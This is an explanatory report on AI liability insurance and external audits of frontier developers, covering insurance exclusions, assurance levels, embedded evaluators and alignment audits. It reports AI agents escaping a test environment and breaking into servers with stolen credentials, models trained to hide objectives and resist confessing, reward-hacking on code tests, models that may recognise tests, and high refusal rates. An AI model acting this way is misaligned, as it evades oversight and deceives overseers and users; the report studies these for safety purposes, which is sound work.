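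Insurers also need losses to be largely independent of one another. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year out of 500. But if all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one flaw causes every claim, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital.

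Finally, the insurer needs a control it can measure. An insurer can inspect a sprinkler system and expect the system to work the same way next year, but a developer may replace its model a month after the audit. Two developers could also pass Illinois's compulsory audits while running very different risks, since each writes its own framework. Without independent evaluations of models, underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. A good audit could help most by reducing that uncertainty. In the table's last column, the insurer sets aside $6 million instead of $10 million because of the audit, and the discount more than doubles.

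The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability in 2025. AI failed three, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), including those on the size of the largest possible loss and the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer can find out. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, also sponsored the paper, which recommends Fathom's system of private verification.

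### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most of the evidence on AI insurance concerns businesses that use AI, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. Their older policies often covered accidents involving AI because the wording did not mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurance start-up, published a report with co-authors including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, the report estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. Insurers cannot have given discounts for controlling risks they had not priced.

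Insurers are ending silent cover, often by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies.

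More than 60 insurers have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, and regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if the plaintiff merely mentions AI. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes similar "absolute" exclusions in the policies that protect directors and employers. Insurers may choose not to use an exclusion even after regulators approve it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

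These exclusions apply regardless of a policyholder's governance, so a hospital that tests its chatbot every month loses the same cover as one that never tests it.

The insurance scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect policies that expressly cover AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny business to one worth $16.6 billion in the United States. Such cover may well become available, but insurers could sell plenty of it without charging careful companies less.

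*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that insurance coverage for AI threats is already mixed. It checks 55 threats, including invented facts, deepfake fraud and poisoned training data, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded the 1,430 combinations from public material. In 969 of them, the product did not address the threat or the evidence was too thin to judge. In the other 461, the product claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of cases, was silent in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%.

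For these figures, the researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, and they warn that the share would be substantially smaller if it were based on the actual policies. They also found no published record of losses over time for any of the specialist products.

A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents and found little connection between what insurers claimed to cover and what went wrong. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common problem in recent incidents. Public records probably miss many less noticeable failures like drift, so insurers may have better reasons for their choices than the comparison suggests. Still, outsiders cannot tell from the coverage whether insurers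 know which AI risks cost the most, let alone how much an audit reduces those risks.

The most precise specialist product may be aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system falls short. This makes pricing easier because the system's measured performance defines both the control and the insured loss. Other insurers ask about governance more broadly. Beazley, for example, requires applicants to answer structured questions about it to get cover. The specialist policies are small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

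### AIUC-1 and testing as a condition of cover

AIUC has tied audits to insurance most directly. It helped create AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover and makes certification a condition of its insurance. Outside testers re-examine certified agents every quarter so that certification accounts for changes to the product. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice products, is a policyholder.

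This arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary certificate because a weak standard would eventually hurt AIUC's business. If an insured agent passes the tests and then causes an expensive accident, the insurance has to pay. But AIUC also gains when more companies want its certificate. It had been selling cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues examined the market, and it has published no claims record that would let an outsider check whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

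AIUC also has no obvious way to calculate a discount, because it requires the certificate and so has no uncertified customers to compare with certified ones. Companies that pass become eligible to buy insurance, which could be worth more to them than a discount because business customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers.

AIUC-1 gives little direct support to the claim about frontier developers. It tests a company's product, which is often built on someone else's model. A voice agent can pass every quarterly test even if the developer of the underlying model follows none of its own safety framework.

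### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

The largest developers need far more cover than these specialist policies offer. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by the insurance broker Aon, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

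Kalinich also said, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a flaw in a widely used model. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses that accumulate this way.

Anthropic gave a similar warning in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It said a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list alarming possibilities in a prospectus partly to protect themselves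 from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings were not forecasts. But Aon, which earns money by finding insurance for such companies, describes the same shortage of cover.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers also reports that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising and that some of its promises to compensate others have no upper limit. These facts do not show that insurers ignored Anthropic's governance, which includes a detailed safety framework and METR's review of parts of its risk reports. Outsiders cannot see the premiums, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic would have paid more without the framework and reviews.

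Even a convincing audit could not solve the capacity problem. Suppose every insurer accepts, after an audit, that a $100 billion accident has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, but an insurer with $20 billion of capital still cannot promise to pay $100 billion. Losses would also still be correlated when thousands of businesses rely on the same model.

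OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive can buy further cover from reinsurers, but a discount from the captive itself means little because the group is setting the price it charges itself. The captive's staff also answer to the company whose safety they would have to judge.

Developers pass some of the risk to their customers instead. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for certain intellectual property claims. A business that uses OpenAI's models may therefore need insurance more than it would if OpenAI accepted full responsibility. An injured outsider has not agreed to these terms and can still sue OpenAI.

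Safety records can even put existing cover at risk. General liability policies commonly exclude harm that the customer expected or intended. If an auditor warns a developer about a danger and the developer releases the model unchanged, its insurer may use that warning to argue that the harm was no accident. In February 2026, according to CSIS, a Delaware judge sided with insurers in such a dispute, ruling that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims.

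### Whether cyber insurers rewarded good security

AI insurance has little history, so both sides of the debate argue from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, hosts both essays but endorses neither. Trout works for AIUC but completed the underlying research before joining.

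Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. According to CSIS's summary of their research, insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks.

Early pricing formulas support this account. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) draws on more than 100 full policies, along with the questionnaires and formulas insurers used. Many insurers charged a flat rate. Others based the premium on factors such as the company's revenue and industry, and only the more sophisticated formulas considered particular security controls. Under the simpler formulas, two retailers of the same size would pay the same price even if one had far better security.

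Insurers became stricter when ransomware began to cost them money. The rating agency Fitch calculated that claims and related legal costs consumed 73% of premiums on standalone American cyber policies in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers also began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with helping to make it standard.

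Much of the reward for good security was being able to buy a policy at all, as it is with AIUC-1. Prices were rising so fast that even a company with good security might pay more than it had the year before.

Insurers have not always checked whether customers had the security controls they claimed. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its servers, which an audit before the sale could have checked. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy.

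Some evidence suggests that companies now get lower prices too. Sophos, which sells security software, surveyed 5,000 IT and security managers in 2024. Among those with cyber insurance, 97% said their companies had improved their defences to help their insurance position. Of these, 76% said this had helped them qualify for cover and 67% said it had got them a better price. But these were the managers' own impressions, and Sophos profits when companies buy more security. The survey supports the claim that discounts exist, but not any estimate of their size.

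Insurers and brokers also have some evidence about which controls work. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that automatically enforced secure settings on their computers were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication, which insurers had pushed hard, were only 1.4 times less likely. Careful companies differ from careless ones in many ways, so neither number isolates the effect of the control. Marsh McLennan could make the comparison only because it had many customers, a standard questionnaire and claims records, none of which frontier AI insurers have on a similar scale.

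Cyber controls are also narrower than governance, and directors' liability insurance is a closer comparison. Core's *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (2000) found that Canadian companies with weaker governance, judged by features such as ownership and board structure, paid higher premiums. This is good evidence that insurers can price governance in principle. However, those insurers could compare many listed companies on public facts, and did not have to judge whether a safety team's tests had been good enough.

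### Can insurers manage without claims data?

Trout argues that the shortage of past claims matters less than it seems. An insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Insurers also know roughly what a copyright lawsuit or a public scandal costs. And cyber insurers can now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on annual questionnaires.

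Nuclear power is Trout's best example of pricing without much data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right. But a reactor runs for decades under federal inspection, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times during a single policy. The example also concerns the average risk across an industry, and an insurer has to know how much safer one plant is than the others before giving it a discount.

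Trout also thinks crude pricing can do some good. If insurers base premiums on a company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys AI, a developer that takes on more risk by expanding will pay more. This is plausible, but it does not help the business case for audits, because an audited developer would pay the same as an otherwise similar unaudited rival. Trout concedes that insurers who price this way lose a key tool for encouraging good behaviour.

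Some insurers have also found it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might become evidence of negligence. This improved the company's chances in court but left it knowing less about how to prevent the next attack. An AI insurer with the same priorities might prefer a customer that keeps fewer safety records. Trout proposes legal disclosure rules that would make it harder to hide unfavourable findings. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect it.

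Trout proposes that AI developers insure against catastrophes through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay according to its risk and its level of activity, and would share the cost of the others' accidents. If OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, each would have a financial reason to want the other audited properly. American nuclear operators already insure some of their risks through a mutual. A mutual of AI developers would have only a few members, all using similar technology, so a very large accident could still bankrupt it. It would also need auditors who could tell which members were riskier.

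## What outside auditors can check about a developer

How well auditors could tell an insurer which developers are riskier depends on the kind of claim they have to check. They are much better equipped to check what a company did, such as whether it ran a test before releasing a model, than how the model behaves, such as whether it ever deceives its users. This is because checking what a company did resembles checking its accounts.

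### Claims about the company and claims about the model

Suppose a developer says it ran 200 safety tests before a release but skipped ten of them. An auditor who picks 30 of the 200 at random and asks for the logs has an 81% chance of picking at least one skipped test. This works because the list of tests is finite and each test either has a log or doesn't. If the auditor suspects that staff invented some logs, it can run those tests itself.

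Auditors can check other claims about the company the same way. If a developer says its chief executive approved a release, the auditor can compare the date of the approval with the date the model went live. If it says only 40 employees can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the auditor can read the list of permissions and try to copy the weights from an account that isn't on it. Security is the hardest of these to check, because a thief will look for a route that nobody listed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may guard its public product well but leave its training systems exposed, and note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

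An auditor can also check whether a developer applied a threshold in its safety framework. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that anyone with the forms could have caught.

Judging whether a model crossed the threshold can be much harder. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor could confirm from the records that Anthropic had compared its models with the threshold, but could not determine from them whether its judgement was right.

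Claims about behaviour are harder still to check, because nobody can list every conversation a model will have. If an auditor runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no deception, it can be 95% confident that the model deceives users in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day could still deceive users in up to about 100,000 of them. That limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. An auditor can't assume this if the model may recognise tests or hide its aims.

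An audit of procedures therefore supports the liability argument better than it supports claims about alignment, because customers need a model that behaves well, while a court may credit a developer for following a sensible process even if the model later misbehaves.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. Their cost estimates, from January 2026, are very rough.

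| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from the outside; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving it | $1 million or more |
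| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; any decision, process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including computer hardware, with surprise inspections by separate teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

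An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could notice a glaring mismatch between a company's policy and its documents, but not one between the documents and what staff do. OpenAI has supported roughly this kind of testing since GPT-4 by letting outside teams try early versions of its models before release.

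At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, reads its decision records and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The auditor could report that the developer followed its own release procedure for a particular model. It can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss deliberate fraud. This matters for the market argument because a dishonest developer that hides evidence well could pass the same audit as an honest one.

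Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 feasible when they wrote, and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they hoped investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

AAL-3 is hard to reach partly because the auditor has to rule out large secret training runs. The auditor can try to do this by comparing the developer's total computing power with the amount its logged projects used. If a developer has 100,000 chips and its logs account for only 92,000, the other 8,000 may have been idle, broken, or used to train an undisclosed model. To tell which, the auditor needs reliable logs and a way to prove that a particular training run produced a particular model. The methods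 for this are immature. The developer would also have to open all its models and decisions to outsiders for years, and someone other than the developer would have to pay those outsiders.

An AAL-4 auditor has to assume that a well-funded developer is trying to cheat. The auditor would need hardware that can prove what it computed and logs that nobody can secretly alter, and might destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty, and think governments would probably have to take part.

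### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

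Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive access to its internal tools and systems. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use these tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR had asked for this change after reviewing the staff survey. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

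Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple close to 1.3 or 3.

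OpenAI divided its programme among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Assessor | Subject and length | Main access | Main limits on publication | Nearest level |
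|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; ongoing | Most internal tools and systems; staff | Redactions, but no veto | AAL-2 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; four months | Unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | Redactions; restrictions on using what staff say | AAL-2, for this subject only |
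| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model saved during training; records of its behaviour | Redactions and delays | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding and fixing problems during training | The inner workings of models | Redactions and delays | None, as it is not an audit |

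METR's work at Anthropic fits AAL-2 because it lasted months and relied on internal data and interviews more than on the company's own conclusions. It falls short of AAL-3, which would require years of engagement and the authority to examine anything. METR's November findings cover how far AI is speeding up research, so an insurer can't use them to judge whether Anthropic protects its model weights.

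*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists what Apollo's team of six will investigate, including whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether models have tried to undermine it inside the company. The team's planned access to training records and unreleased models fits AAL-2. METR's assessment at OpenAI goes into similar depth but begins with a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

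Transluce has the least time, and its conditions are close to AAL-1 except for its access to safety documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to give them further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

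Goodfire may look deeper inside the models than the other evaluators do, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. It could make models safer without letting an outsider confirm any particular claim.

METR took no payment for its assessment at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both accept free computing. Not taking payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves the supply of audits dependent on donors.

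Critics say OpenAI's programme is much narrower than the one Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

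Even a short period of outside testing can be useful. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

### What employees can tell an auditor

A company decides what goes into its documents, but employees can tell an auditor what was left out, such as warnings that never reached the minutes or a test that everyone regards as useless. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders see what they are missing.

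OpenAI gives Apollo a list of employees its team may speak to, and Apollo can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

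Requiring confirmation has some merit, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. The list could also help nervous staff by giving them clear permission to talk. But it lets the company choose most of the witnesses, so it may leave out an engineer with bad news.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a few weeks before it announced these arrangements. On 9 October, it said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

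The researchers dispute OpenAI's account of the firings. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

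OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled or how, so outsiders can't judge whose account is right. A company that allows outside audits still needs confidentiality rules, and an employee can break them while talking to someone the company invited.

Whichever account is correct, the dismissals may discourage other employees from giving auditors awkward information. Employees who do so usually gain nothing personally and may now fear losing their jobs over how they said it. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had already made staff less willing to disagree openly. That is plausible, but it is the view of people in a dispute with the company and does not measure how freely staff now speak.

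Before the audit starts, an auditor could make it easier for staff to speak by getting them written permission, with a clear list of subjects they must avoid. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. Without such protection, silence from staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### How long a finding lasts

One objection to audits is that AI changes too fast for them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer may connect the same model to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different version. An auditor may also examine the company's best-known product while the company uses a riskier model internally.

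An outside review can lag behind the models it covers. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July but came out on 5 November, almost four months later. METR had published an evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

The objection is much stronger against claims about a model's behaviour than against claims about a company's past conduct. If an auditor confirms that a developer ran its tests before a release in July, that remains true in November. A court judging negligence would want to know whether the developer ran those tests, but an insurer pricing next year's policy or a customer about to buy needs to know about the current model.

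Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor might examine management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the models' behaviour continuously. The auditor would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when they no longer hold. None of OpenAI's short pilots is such a system, though METR's continuing presence at Anthropic could grow into one.

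### Whether a developer can end the access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, while a bank can't remove its government supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to Anthropic socially.

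Developers have some reasons not to withdraw access. Amodei and Altman made their promises in public, and both their companies have committed themselves to outside assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so withdrawing an auditor's access would attract attention. But OpenAI's pilots last a few weeks or months, and the company could decline to renew them, which would attract much less attention.

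A developer can also keep its auditor but withhold particular documents. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. Brundage and colleagues would prefer independent mediation, and want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. From 2028, Illinois law will give auditors of the largest developers a legal right to the materials they need, which no voluntary agreement provides.

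### What the public learns

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

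In its August Risk Report, Anthropic also told the public less than it told METR. The public version said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would not have known how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

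Not all audits involve this much secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The pilot examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, whereas the later assessment covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which its competitors would very much want to know.

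Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only on models the company has released. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, the directors will know, but customers and insurers won't unless OpenAI tells them.

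## Whether auditors can tell if a model is aligned

OpenAI's directors will hear about a serious problem in an unreleased model only if Transluce's tests find it. Good records show which tests a developer ran, but not how its model behaves in situations nobody tested.

Some records are evidence about the model itself, such as its training data and transcripts of what it has done since training. An auditor who can read them may learn things that chatting with the model would never reveal.

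### How an alignment audit works

An auditor usually begins with behavioural tests, putting the model in many situations and looking for odd patterns in its replies. The auditor then searches the training data for anything that could have taught the model such a pattern.

The auditor can also inspect the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes to produce each word. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits this activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic, such as flattery or medical advice. If a feature for flattery is active while the model reviews a user's bad business plan, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model is flattering the user. The auditor can test this suspicion by predicting how the model would behave in a new situation if it were true, then putting the model in that situation.

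*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of these methods at Anthropic. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers invented a list of flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They wrote documents describing the flaws and trained a chatbot to exploit those flaws, so it would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. They also trained the chatbot not to reveal this objective when asked.

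Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the chatbot. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective by studying the chatbot's odd replies, internal features and training documents. The fourth team could only send the chatbot messages and did not find it.

This result supports giving auditors deep access, but only one team lacked it, so chance or skill may explain part of the difference. The successful teams also had an easier job than a real auditor would, because the training data included documents that described the flaws. A real flaw might come from thousands of answers that a reward model scored slightly too high, with no document describing the problem.

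### How often auditors find a planted flaw

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exercise on 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it. Then they trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

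The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many snippets of text for the audited model to continue.

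The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Tools for inspecting internal activity helped less than the auditing game might suggest. They raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training. One problem was that the agent sometimes failed to use a good clue. For example, some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking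 general questions about puzzles and code.

These percentages are not estimates for a real audit. A more capable auditor would probably find more, while a flaw that developed gradually during training could be harder to find than one that researchers added to a finished model. The agent also got credit if any of its ten guesses was right, but a real auditor who made one correct accusation and nine false ones would not be much help to a customer.

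Still, the range gives some idea of how informative a clean report is. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and auditors find 58% of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to about 4.5%. If auditors find only 22% of the flaws, the chance falls to about 8%.

Some flaws are much easier to find because the model displays them openly. In the AuditBench trials, ordinary chat was enough to reliably identify excessive flattery. OpenAI and Anthropic also found such problems in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in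 a test for invented facts.

Neither company gave the other its training data or weights, so neither could rule out a hidden objective like the one in the auditing game. By summer 2026, Anthropic was using simulations to test for misbehaviour in its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

### What a clean test proves

The earlier limit of one deception in 1,000 conversations, after 3,000 clean tests, comes from a short formula. If a model fails in a share p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

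(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

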